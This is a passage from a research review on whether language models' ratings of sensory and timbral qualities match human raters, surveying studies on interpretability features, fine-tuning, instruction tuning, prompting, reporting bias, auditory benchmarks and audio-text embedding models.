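Neither missing senses nor missing information explains the motor results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, scored 0.12, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, from the same company, scored 0.69. Gemini surely has at least as much information about which things move, so it may have interpreted the question differently from the human raters. If so, its low score reflects that interpretation more than its knowledge of movement.

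Rating words in lists, which Conde, Grandury and colleagues warn against, may also have lowered the small models' scores. The format can't fully explain the low sensory scores, because Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.6 for emotion and social content in the same format.

### Features inside two Gemma models

Chlapanis and colleagues then searched the internal states of the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models for information missing from the models' ratings. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal state as a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. Each feature tends to be active for a recognisable kind of content, such as food or family.

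To find relevant features, the researchers took 425 nouns, most of them strongly sensory, emotional or social, and had another model write ten sentences ending in each. They removed the final noun and recorded which features were active just before Gemma would have to supply it. Features that were active for at least five nouns of one kind became candidates. The researchers then gave Gemma the 751 nouns from the rating task in prompts asking for their properties, and correlated each candidate's activity with people's ratings.

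For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. On some, including sensory dimensions, it matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. This is the most direct evidence that a rating can leave out information the model has.

Choosing the best feature after seeing the human ratings exaggerates the match, but probably not by much. With 751 words, the best of 100,000 pure-noise features would reach a correlation of only about 0.16. A more serious problem is that a feature can follow the ratings without representing the quality itself. One of the sensory features in the 4-billion model, with a correlation of 0.575, mostly responds to edible things. Such a feature could help a model rate which nouns relate to taste, but not which of two foods is more sour.

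Making the sensory feature more active raised the share of sensory properties in the model's lists by 5.3 percentage points, and making a feature for internal states more active raised the share of internal-state properties by 9.4 points. Chlapanis and colleagues regard this only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly. They call the analysis exploratory because it covers two models from one family.

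### Training a model on people's ratings

If a model has the information and only fails to express it on the scale, showing it how people use the scale should bring its ratings closer to theirs. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, by Minghua Wu and colleagues, tests this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the Lancaster ratings and a similar set of Dutch ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

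Wu and colleagues made three versions of the model. They trained the first on English ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five body parts, 25,938 examples in all. They trained the second on Dutch ratings of the same number of words, but only for the senses, and the third on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception. They then tested all three on 1,572 words held out from the rating data, asking for one rating at a time with the temperature at zero.

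The main measure was representational similarity analysis, applied to each word's profile of 11 ratings.

| Model | Match with English ratings (ρ) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 0.19 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 |

Training on questions about perception produced only a small gain. On five of the 11 dimensions, including hearing and smell, the resulting model did no better than the original. On touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, while training on English ratings raised it to 0.83. The model trained on questions also rated largely the same words well and badly as the original did (a correlation of 0.66). For the model trained on English ratings, that correlation was close to zero.

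The gains from training on ratings have two possible explanations. The model may already have had the relevant knowledge and learned to map it onto the scale. Or it may have learned the raters' habits, such as giving most words a fairly high score for vision and a low one for taste, along with the kinds of words that are exceptions.

The gains on unseen words support the view that the model knows more than its ratings show. After training on English ratings of 2,358 words, the model gave the unseen word "shouter" high scores for hearing and for use of the mouth, as people did. The training ratings can't have taught it what a shouter does, so that information must have been in the model already. The Dutch results also support this view, because the model can't have produced them by copying patterns tied to particular English words.

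But the Dutch raters answered much the same question as the English ones and presumably shared many of their habits, so a model that had learned those habits would also do well in both languages. Training on Dutch ratings improved the match for the body parts, which those ratings didn't cover, from 0.11 to 0.35. The improvement could come from hidden knowledge of movement, but learning how raters generally use a scale from 0 to 5 could have a similar effect.

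The weak result from the multiple-choice questions suggests that practice in recalling facts about perception doesn't teach a model to rate. But Wu and colleagues trained the model on about 32 times as many English rating examples as questions, which may explain some of the difference. The model may also have memorised some of the published Lancaster ratings, and fine-tuning may have made them easier to retrieve.

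The original model's result for vision supports both interpretations over the view that models fail because they lack senses. GPT-4o-mini accepts images as well as text, yet its vision ratings correlated at -0.08 with people's, the worst of all 11 dimensions. A model that can describe a photograph has plenty of information about which things people see. Its poor ratings probably have more to do with what "experienced by seeing" means to raters, who had to apply the phrase to abstract words as well as visible things.

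Both interpretations are probably partly right, with the model using knowledge it already had and the raters' examples showing it which parts the question called for. A better test would train a model on ratings for some qualities, then test it on different qualities with a different scale and different raters. A model that had only learned the Lancaster raters' habits should do little better on this test than it did before training.

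Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because most words get almost the same low rating for taste, which gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning has less room to help when the correlation is already high. Conde, Grandury and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation for word familiarity from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Training for conversation

After learning to predict text, nearly all the models in these studies went through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This could change how they talk about the senses.

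Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (*The Zero Body Problem*, 2025) compared short stories by people with stories by 19 models for the same 1,000 prompts. They scored each story on the 11 Lancaster dimensions and concreteness by looking up its words in published norms and giving more weight to rarer words. Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of the 12 measures. Most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less sensory language than people, while Google's Gemini models used more.

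The models that wrote less about the senses did not necessarily encode less information about them. Hicke and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to predict a story's sensory scores from the internal states of five language models, most of them small and old. The probes explained 30% to 60% of the variance on most dimensions and up to about 85% for concreteness, so even weak models represent how sensory a passage is.

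Hicke and colleagues then examined a public dataset from Anthropic that developers have used to train models on people's preferences. It contains 44,848 pairs of replies, and in each pair people chose one reply and rejected the other. The rejected replies used significantly more sensory language on eight of the 12 measures, including vision, touch and smell. The kinds of sensory language most common in rejected replies also tended to be the kinds that most Llama, Phi and Qwen models underused in their stories.

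This suggests that instruction tuning discourages sensory language, but the evidence is preliminary. The correlations are based on 12 measures per model, and all 19 models were instruction-tuned, with no untuned versions for comparison. Microsoft has disclosed using the Anthropic data for its Phi models, but Hicke and colleagues don't know which data the developers of many proprietary models used. The Gemini models show the reverse pattern, so developers' choices matter more than instruction tuning itself. Hearing and taste also showed no significant difference between chosen and rejected replies, so the result is little evidence about descriptions of instruments.

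Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models before and after instruction tuning in their listing task. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 4B's match with people was 0.41 before tuning and 0.37 after, and Qwen3 8B's was 0.45 and 0.36. Both models also mentioned internal states more often before tuning. However, the untuned models needed extra worked examples to follow the task, which can change the kinds of property a model lists. Neither study measured how instruction tuning affects ratings on a scale.

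### Asking a model to "see" or "hear"

Most rating prompts ask for only a number, so the model can't first write anything that might help it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that what a model writes first can matter. They gave captions of pictures or recorded sounds to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were trained only on text. One prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, another asked it to imagine hearing it, and a third did neither. The model then wrote up to 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal states over the course of writing.

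They compared these states with those of two other models, one trained only on images and one only on sounds, which had processed the actual pictures and recordings. For each caption, they found the ten others that the language model represented most similarly, then did the same for the matching picture or sound using the image or sound model. The score was the share of neighbours the two lists had in common, so three out of ten would give 0.3.

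The "see" prompt moved the 32-billion-parameter language model closer to the image model and further from the sound model, and the "hear" prompt did the reverse. One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. After the "see" prompt, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

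The gain depended on descriptions that were both sensory and suited to the particular scene. The match with the image model fell when Wang and colleagues added ten random visual words to each caption, and it fell further when they replaced the captions with random visual words. It also fell when they had the model's text rewritten without its sensory words.

The cues "see" and "hear" helped only if the model wrote something. When the researchers measured its internal state straight after the caption, adding a cue made the match worse. A rating prompt that says "answer only with a number" closely resembles that condition, so it may miss knowledge that a model could bring out by describing the sound or object first.

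But Wang and colleagues didn't collect any ratings, and a closer match with an image model may not mean a closer match with people. They did find a small practical gain. When Qwen3 14B answered questions about pictures from captions alone, prompting it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1. Writing more can also lead a model to make mistakes. With the "see" prompt, it mistook a map of a Martian crater called Suess for something related to Dr. Seuss.

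The language models consistently matched the sound model less closely than the image model. Wang and colleagues suggest that sound models pick up patterns such as frequency, rhythm and timbre, which correspond less directly to words than the objects in a picture do. A version of the sound model that had also learned from human labels for the sounds matched the language models much better. A prompt can only bring out what a model has learned, and much of what listeners hear in a note may never have been put into words.

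## What written knowledge an answer about a sound can draw on

How fully people have described a sound in words depends on the sound and on the question. One example is a low note on the bass clarinet, a large clarinet that plays about an octave below the ordinary one. In the listening study by Reymore and colleagues, this note was a C two octaves below middle C, the same pitch as the low notes of the trombone and the cello. ChatGPT received only the instrument's name and the words "low-register".

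A model asked to rate this note on "deep, thick, heavy", "woody" and "focused, compact" could draw on five kinds of written knowledge. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind supports an answer.

| Kind of knowledge | deep, thick, heavy | woody | focused, compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by musicians | strong | one clear remark | hints of the opposite |
| How the instrument makes its sound | strong | unreliable | almost none |
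| Relations among words | strong | some | misleading |
| Metaphors that link the senses | strong | weak | weak |
| Published survey results | weak | weak | weak |

Across all 24 sounds, Siedenburg and Saitis found that ChatGPT's ratings matched listeners' closely on "deep" and reliably on "woody", but not reliably on "focused, compact". Instrument and register together explained 53% of the variance in listeners' ratings for "deep", 13% for "woody" and 2% for "focused, compact". A model that fails on the last scale may lack information, but there is also very little in listeners' ratings that it could predict from the instrument and register.

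### What musicians have written

Timbre and Orchestration's web page *Bass clarinet* collects remarks about the instrument from orchestration textbooks, which teach composers how to write for each instrument. None of the writers calls the bass clarinet "deep", perhaps because its name makes that obvious. But the composer Gordon Jacob mentions the "thick reediness" of low clarinets, and others describe the low register as "dark", "full" and "rich". These descriptions are enough to justify a high score on the first scale.

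Writers use much the same words for other low notes. *Bassoon*, a teaching page from Instrument Studies for Eyes and Ears, describes the instrument's lowest register as heavy and dark. Such descriptions help a model tell low notes from high ones, but are less useful for telling one low instrument from another.

Jacob also calls the bottom octave and a half of the bass clarinet "extremely rich, woody, and quite unlike anything else". This describes the right instrument and register but is hard to convert into a rating. The woodiest of the 24 sounds in the listening study averaged only 3.35 out of 5, so a model that answered 5 because of the word "extremely" would be well above the listeners' average for any of them.

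Nobody on the page calls the bass clarinet focused or compact. Cecil Forsyth, writing in 1914, complained of "windiness and flabbiness" over its whole range, and a later textbook calls its high register "diffused". A model could infer a low score from these remarks, though the first is one old opinion and the second is about a different register from the one being rated. The model would have more to go on for the cello, because Timbre and Orchestration's *Cello* includes a remark that the instrument is "well focused" as a bass.

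Textbook writers most often describe the bass clarinet as "rich" and "dark", and neither word is on any of the 20 scales. Concert reviews and players' forums also describe the instrument, but reviewers are usually judging a performance, and players are often comparing reeds or mouthpieces. A model therefore has to translate most of what people have written into the terms used on the scales.

### Reasoning from how the instrument works

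A model can also infer some qualities from facts about the instrument. A clarinet behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, and the lowest frequency of such a tube is the speed of sound (343 metres per second) divided by four times its length. A tube 1.3 metres long gives 343 / (4 × 1.3), or about 66 hertz, close to the C in the listening study. An ordinary clarinet, about 60 centimetres long, gives about 143 hertz, just over an octave higher. Anyone who knows that the bass clarinet is a long clarinet can therefore predict that it sounds deep.

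The same physics helps predict the bass clarinet's timbre. A tube closed at one end favours odd multiples of its lowest frequency, so a note at 66 hertz also has strong components at about 198 and 330 hertz. If the note is a C, these are a G and an E, and the three together make a major chord. On the *Bass clarinet* page, the composer Walter Piston remarks that one can often hear these chords when the instrument plays alone. But a model with all this information would still need evidence of which word listeners use for such a sound, because that can't be worked out from the physics.

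Whether an instrument is made of wood doesn't reliably predict how "woody" listeners will rate its sound. It fits for the bass clarinet, which is usually wooden. But listeners rated the low flute woodier than the low oboe, although most modern flutes are metal and most oboes are wooden. They also rated the high trombone woodier than the high violin. Reymore and colleagues found no sign that knowing an instrument's material drove the ratings.

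For "focused, compact", neither the length of the tube nor the reed suggests an answer.

### Related words and borrowed words

A model can also use relations among words. If writers use "dark", "thick" and "heavy" for the same notes, and "bright", "sparkling" and "shrill" for others, a model that has read a note described as "dark" and "thick" can infer that it should score high on "heavy" and low on "sparkling".

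Listeners made the same connections, but loosely. In their individual ratings, "deep" correlated at 0.43 with "raspy" and at -0.42 with "sparkling". These were the strongest of the 190 correlations between scales, and only 12 reached 0.30 in either direction. The correlations are weak partly because individual ratings are noisy and partly because the scales were designed to overlap as little as possible. Knowing a note's score on one scale helps only a little in predicting its scores on the others.

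Related words can also mislead a model. In most text, "focused" presumably describes attention or a lens, and "compact" a car or a camera. Since "compact" suggests something small, a model might give a bass instrument a low score because the instrument is large, regardless of its tone.

People borrow many of their words for sound from other senses. Saitis and Weinzierl's *The Semantics of Timbre* also mentions words that imitate sounds, such as "buzzing", and abstract terms such as "rich" and "complex".

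The borrowing follows patterns that a model can learn. Reymore and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people matched sounds with colours and chose brown for the bassoon, cello and tuba, and yellow for the violin. The patterns can differ between languages. In a 2014 study they also cite, English speakers' ratings on words about mass fell as pitch rose, while Greek speakers' ratings on words about light varied with pitch. A model trained mostly on English may therefore learn the English patterns, which are the right ones for predicting English speakers' ratings.

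These metaphors support a high score for "deep" but say little about "woody", and they offer no clear answer for "focused".

### Survey results a model may have read

Models newer than the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have been trained on the listening study, but the article contains little about the bass clarinet's low note. Reymore and colleagues list average scores only for the top-rated sound on each scale, and the bass clarinet appears there once, for how "open" its high note is (3.25). The other averages are points on graphs, so a model could reproduce the low note's "woody" rating from memory only if it had learned from the released data.

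The earlier ratings of 34 imagined instruments in *A Model of the Cognitive Linguistics of Musical Instrument Timbre Qualia* might help more, but a language model that had memorized them would still have to adjust them for register.

It would also be hard to tell from a model's answers whether it remembered the results. A model that had memorised the averages could give the same rating for "deep" as one that had inferred it from textbooks. The two would be more likely to differ on "focused, compact", because other sources give almost no help with that scale. If a newer model suddenly matched listeners closely on it, that would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

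### Facts that people leave out

Text can contain little information even about things that everyone knows. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection, presumably because readers already assume bananas are yellow.

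*The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The study counted how often writers attach a colour to an object's name. They did so less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several or no fixed colour. The colours they mentioned for single-colour objects were also a worse guide to the objects' true colours.

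A model that copied such counts would give green as the colour of bananas, as some early models did. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested whether larger models do better. They gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities it assigned to 11 colours. The correct answers came from people's judgements of 521 objects, 198 of which had a single typical colour.

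For those 198 objects, choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. Three smaller models from earlier work scored between 34% and 43%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM scored 53.0% with 8 billion parameters, 73.2% with 62 billion and 80.8% with 540 billion. The largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%.

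As PaLM grew, the correlation between its answers and people's judgements across all 521 objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while their correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. The larger models therefore did not improve by copying the counts more closely. This is good evidence that a model can learn information that the simplest word counts lack.

It doesn't show how the larger models closed the gap. Liu and colleagues counted only phrases in which the colour comes directly before the object, but longer passages may also give an object's typical colour, such as a description of a banana in a children's book. Larger models may be better at remembering those passages. They may also have learned that "most bananas" should be matched with the usual colour, whereas "a green banana" describes one banana. In either case the text contained the information, but a simple count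 misses it.

A more recent study, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), gives less reason for optimism about size. It examines models trained on captioned pictures and argues that reporting bias in the captions causes their difficulties with kinds of reasoning that people find basic. It concludes from scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with the size of a model and its training data, that larger models and more data of the same kind won't help. The researchers got promising results by giving caption writers different instructions, but they lacked the resources to produce training data that way at scale. They also acknowledge that scaling laws could break down at much larger sizes.

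The two findings are compatible if captions leave out more than books do. A caption writer can assume the reader sees the photograph, so they have little reason to mention what it plainly shows, but a textbook writer assumes the reader doesn't know the subject yet.

For musical sound, the textbooks should therefore have less reporting bias than everyday writing, but they are still biased towards what makes an instrument distinctive. Their remarks on the bass clarinet include that it is "incapable of joyful expression" and deserves the nickname "Bass-goblin". Such remarks don't help much in rating how "sustained, even" it sounds.

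### Whether well-documented words do better

If gaps in the written record cause the mismatches, models should do better on common words for sound than on rare ones. *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation* tested this with 52 concepts, ranging from well-documented words such as "bright" and "warm" to "susurrous" and eight Japanese words that imitate sounds. Its two models had to predict measurements of seven qualities, including brightness, roughness and warmth. The measurements came from recordings that 12 people had all matched to the right word.

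The study found no consistent effect of how well documented a word was. The choice of model mattered much more. The smaller model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.357 with the measurements, and its errors were slightly larger than if it had always given the average of a large collection of sounds. The larger model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.729 and were clearly more accurate than that baseline.

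This is evidence against a simple version of the view that models fail where little has been written, but the test covered only 52 words. The documentation score also relied on literature about timbre and on how common a word is in English, which may not reflect a model's training data. The Japanese words are rare in English, but a model trained on many languages could have learned them well from Japanese text.

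### Tests of auditory knowledge

Two recent benchmarks test models on questions about sound without playing them any audio. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tests four text-only models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five tasks. The table compares their accuracy with the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Questions | Most common answer | Four text-only models |
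|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two instruments sounds higher | 3,625 | 52.1% | 42.5–57.2% |
| Which of two sounds lasts longer | 1,645 | 56.1% | 53.7–55.8% |
| Which of two sounds is louder | 445 | 57.3% | 46.3–58.7% |
| Which animal makes a sound | 942 | 26.7% | 56.3–72.4% |
| Reasoning about a described scene | 75 | 25.3% | 68.0–72.0% |

The models did well where the sound has a name. Writers use "meow" about cats, so a model can match the word to the animal from text. The models did little better than guessing on the three comparisons, probably for different reasons. For loudness and duration, the right answers come from measurements of a collection of recordings. A clip's loudness depends partly on how someone recorded it, which can't be inferred from the sound's name.

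The pitch result seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.92 that Marjieh and colleagues found between GPT-4's similarity ratings of tones and people's, but the two studies used different tasks. Marjieh and colleagues gave the frequency of each tone, so GPT-4 only had to compare two frequencies. Ok and colleagues gave the names of instruments, so their models first had to recall how high each one plays. These tasks would produce different scores even if all the models had the same knowledge. GPT-4 is also much larger than any of the four models that Ok and colleagues tested.

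ChatGPT's correlation of 0.86 for "deep" is a closer comparison, since ChatGPT also had only the instruments' names. But its prompt gave the register, and the eight instruments were familiar. Without a register, the question may not have a clear answer, because the ranges of many instruments overlap. The benchmark must also include many instruments that few people write about, since 3,625 pairs require at least 86 instruments if each pair appears only once.

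The lowest pitch score, 42.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, is too low to be explained by a simple preference for one answer, since a model that always gave the same answer would score either 52.1% or 47.9%. Either many of Qwen's replies were unusable, or it had information about the instruments and applied it the wrong way round.

Results from fine-tuning support the second possibility. Ok and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, apparently on pitch questions about other sound sources, and its score rose to 75.3%. The model still had been given no audio, so much of what it needed must have been in its text training. Some of the gain could come from learning to use clues in the names, such as "bass". Its score for duration fell from 55.4% to 42.1%, which suggests that it had learned to answer one kind of question rather than to reason about sound in general.

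### Questions about written facts

Models do much better on questions about facts that people write down. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, created AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 four-option questions on music, everyday sounds, speech, audio quality and technical matters. Three leading models drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those that two people with a background in audio both approved.

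Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 45.9% (Llama-2-7B) and 86.4% (Phi-4-14B). Five proprietary models scored between 91.9% and 96.1%. Three of these had drafted the questions, which gave them an unfair advantage, but the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, still scored 92.9% and 91.9%.

Three models took both benchmarks, and their results show how different the two kinds of question are.

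| Model | AKB-2000, all questions | AKB-2000, music | AuditoryBench++, pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 87.3% | 42.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 70.0% | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 75.6% | 52.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on AKB-2000, which tests general knowledge about sound, but lowest on deciding which instrument sounds higher. A high AKB-2000 score is therefore weak evidence that a model can rate the sound of a bass clarinet. Language models generated the test's questions, and two people had to be able to agree on each answer, which favours facts that someone has already put into words.

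Ten of the 12 open-weight models did worst on phonetics, or how words sound when spoken. The 12 models averaged only 48.7% on questions about rhyme, where guessing scores 25%. They struggled to say whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme, or which words sound the same, such as "flour" and "flower". Lu and colleagues see this as a basic limit of training on text, which teaches a model how words relate in meaning but never exposes it to their sound.

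Written text does record how words sound, however, in pronouncing dictionaries and in the many poems that rhyme. A better explanation may be that a model seldom needs this information to predict the next word. "Flour" appears near "butter" and "flower" near "petal", and neither context depends on the two words sounding alike. The proprietary models scored 89% to 95% on phonetics, but some of them were also trained on speech, so their scores don't show whether text alone is enough.

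Lu and colleagues also tested how much of a recording can be put into words. Gemini 2.5 Pro listened to recordings and wrote a detailed description of each, and models then answered questions from the descriptions alone. Gemini scored 70.9% and 71.8% this way on two sets of questions, compared with 71.6% and 74.7% when it had the recordings. But its descriptions include only what it noticed, so the small gap may also mean that it doesn't get much more out of a recording than it can put into words. On the music questions in the second set, answers from its descriptions were right only 49% of the time.

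### Bouba and kiki

Most people match the invented word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. Such links between a word's sound and its meaning are called sound symbolism. They are not purely a matter of convention, because people sense them in words nobody has taught them, but they may have left traces in ordinary vocabulary that a model can learn from spelling.

The famous pair of names is a poor test because a model has probably read about it. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (Loakman, Li and Lin, 2024) used less familiar pairs, such as "Zaki" and "Umbu", and asked models that accept images which name suited a pictured object. For spiky and round things, the models' choices mostly agreed with people's no more often than chance. They agreed more often on size, and GPT-4 matched people more than 90% of the time on some pairs, such as "Zil" for tiny things and "Zal" for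 huge ones.

*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both text and audio on 2,930 invented words. On average, the models beat the baseline on 68% of the scales for these words, such as sharp or round, and on 84% for real words that imitate what they describe. But the pattern of their scores across scales correlated with people's at 0.579 at most, and the larger models matched people less closely than a smaller one did.

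*Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models rated written nonsense words that differ by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", on nine qualities including size and brightness. English readers chose the word that the models' ratings predicted 65.7% of the time across all 220 pairs of letters. Native speakers of five languages, who heard the words without seeing them, chose the predicted word 68.4% of the time on 40 randomly chosen pairs. The models had therefore learned from spelling much of a pattern that people respond to in speech.

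Zhao suspects that people get the pattern from producing speech. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people also show it, and they lose it when experimenters restrain the parts of the mouth that form sounds. A language model has no mouth, so it must have learned the pattern another way, most likely from words whose sounds fit their meanings.

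## Whether hearing or sight brings a model's ratings closer to people's

In 2023, ChatGPT rated the trombone from the instrument's name alone. Many newer models accept recordings and photographs, so researchers can check whether adding sound or images brings a model's ratings closer to people's.

The three explanations predict different results. If models' ratings differ from people's because models lack senses, adding a sense should help most with the qualities it conveys, so pictures should improve ratings of colour and recordings should improve ratings of timbre. If text provides most of the information needed for a rating, a new sense should help little with qualities that writers have described well and more with those they have left out. If models have the information but use the rating scale incorrectly, a new sense should change little, and showing them how people rate should help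 more.

A model that accepts sounds or images may also rate them badly because it hasn't learned how people label them. Similarly, someone who grew up listening to oboes but speaks no English can hear the instrument but can't rate how "nasal" it sounds, because they don't know the word.

### The same model with and without images

Xu and colleagues linked GPT-4's better ratings to its training on images, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in size and many other ways. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their 30 models included pairs in which developers had taken a text model and trained it further on pictures with accompanying text. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, for example, starts from the text model Mistral-7B. Both had the same text training beforehand, so a difference between their scores should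 come from the further training.

The pairing is imperfect because the later stage includes captions and written instructions, and a gain could come from those words. It still avoids most of the differences that would confound a comparison between a commercial model and its successor.

Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, each with four options. One question is whether frying or steaming fish is usually louder, and another is which food is least likely to taste bitter. The models received only the words, so the test measures whether training on images gave them knowledge they can use without a picture. Each model answered every question twice, with the options in a different order the second time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after image training.

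| Text model | All questions | Sight | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

The average gain from images was 2.3 percentage points, with 2.7 on the questions about sight and 1.4 on the rest. The missing-senses view predicts a larger gain on the sight questions, but both gains are tiny. With 1,400 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.3 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, although all four pairs improved overall. Model size mattered far more. The instruction-tuned Qwen2 text model scored 47.8% with 7 billion parameters and 62.3% with 72 billion, a gain about six times the average gain from images.

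The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, compared with 86.0% for people. Alibaba's text-only Qwen-Max scored 68.7%. The human figure is only a rough benchmark because it comes from seven graduate students who together answered a quarter of the questions.

Claude scored below the students only on the questions about sight, the one external sense it had. It scored 92% on sound, 92% on taste and 92.5% on smell, slightly above the students each time. On questions about letters and numbers, such as which way a 7 opens after a turn of 45 degrees, it scored 44.8% and the students scored 93%. The gaps were similar on questions about body positions and folded shapes.

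This fits poorly with the view that missing senses cause the mismatches. But many of the questions about sight required mentally rotating or cutting a shape, while those about sound mostly involved comparing familiar noises, so the results don't show that models know more about sounds than about sights. Claude may also have had a small advantage, because Yang and colleagues used it to brainstorm draft questions, although they discarded most of its suggestions.

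In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether each model represented a sensory word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite, using 349 sets of three words such as "small", "little" and "big". Guessing would score 50%. Image training made little difference in most pairs of text-only and image-trained models, and it lowered the score of BERT, an early Google text model, from 72.2% to 64.2%. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, scored highest on visual words, at 75.4%. It has no text-only counterpart, so its score is only a hint that the way a model learns from pictures matters.

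Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,120 of the questions and tested it on the other 280. Its score rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, a gain roughly nine times the average gain from images, which suggests that learning how to answer helped more than sight did. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the question writers' habits. On questions comparing named colours, such as burgundy and red, the trained model scored 100%, while the students scored 66%. Three Qwen2 models gained almost nothing from the same questions, though they were trained with a lighter method and a shorter answer format.

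The newest models in the study date from November 2024. The questions also had right answers, and a model can correctly answer that frying is louder than steaming without being able to rate the loudness of either as a listener would.

### Matching words to recordings

Tests on instrument sounds address the original question more directly, because the models receive the sound itself. A joint language–audio model has one network that turns recordings into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned recordings makes the lists for a recording and its caption more similar. Researchers can then measure how similar the lists for an oboe note and the word "bright" are without asking the model for a rating, which avoids errors from misreading a rating scale.

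*Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* did this for 61 instruments, 37 Chinese and 24 Western. Thirty-four musically trained listeners had rated a short clip of each instrument on a nine-point scale for 16 descriptions. For each description, the study correlated the model's 61 closeness scores with the listeners' average ratings.

| Model | Mean correlation | Descriptions with a positive correlation |
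|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.117 | 12 of 16 |
| MS-CLAP | 0.027 | 7 of 16 |
| OpenFLAM | 0.021 | 7 of 16 |
| MuQ-MuLan | -0.011 | 7 of 16 |

If a model's ratings of timbre words were unrelated to people's, about half the correlations would be positive by chance. Three of the four models did no better than that. The chance of getting 12 or more positive correlations out of 16 is about 4% for one such model, and roughly 15% for at least one of four. These odds are rough, because descriptions such as "bright" and "dark" aren't independent, but even LAION-CLAP's result is weak evidence of a match.

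The captions are a likely reason. According to the study, the text that accompanies recordings often leaves out qualities such as warmth and raspiness. Someone labelling a clip will write "saxophone solo" but seldom mention that the saxophone is raspy. The models learned to connect sounds with captions that mostly just name them.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers altered recordings of a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble, using settings that ordinary people had chosen to match particular words. Some settings added reverberation, the lingering sound of a large room, and others changed the balance between low and high frequencies. As the researchers strengthened the reverberation, LAION-CLAP placed the recordings closer to the intended word in 83% of cases. For frequency balance, the figure was 62%, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the words.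 The models did best with words such as "church", "echo" and "spacious", which people might well use in a caption because they describe a place or an obvious effect.

A model can do well on a related task without any recordings. The larger model in *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation* predicted software measurements of sounds fairly well from words alone, though these are probably easier to predict than listeners' ratings. The smaller model predicted them poorly, and little of its error came from misusing the scale, since stretching and shifting its answers to best fit the measurements cut its average error only from 0.538 to 0.472.

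### Whether the information is in the sound

The failure to match words could mean that the audio network doesn't register the differences people hear. Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, tested this without words. They collected 21 sets of ratings, covering 334 sounds and 2,614 pairs, from earlier experiments in which people judged how alike two sounds are. For each way of representing sound, they measured the distances between the sounds and compared them with people's judgements.

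One of Tian and colleagues' measures compares three sounds at a time. If listeners find a clarinet closer to an oboe than to a trumpet, the representation scores a point when it also places the clarinet closer to the oboe. Tian and colleagues left out cases in which people's two ratings were almost equal, because listeners may not hear such small differences.

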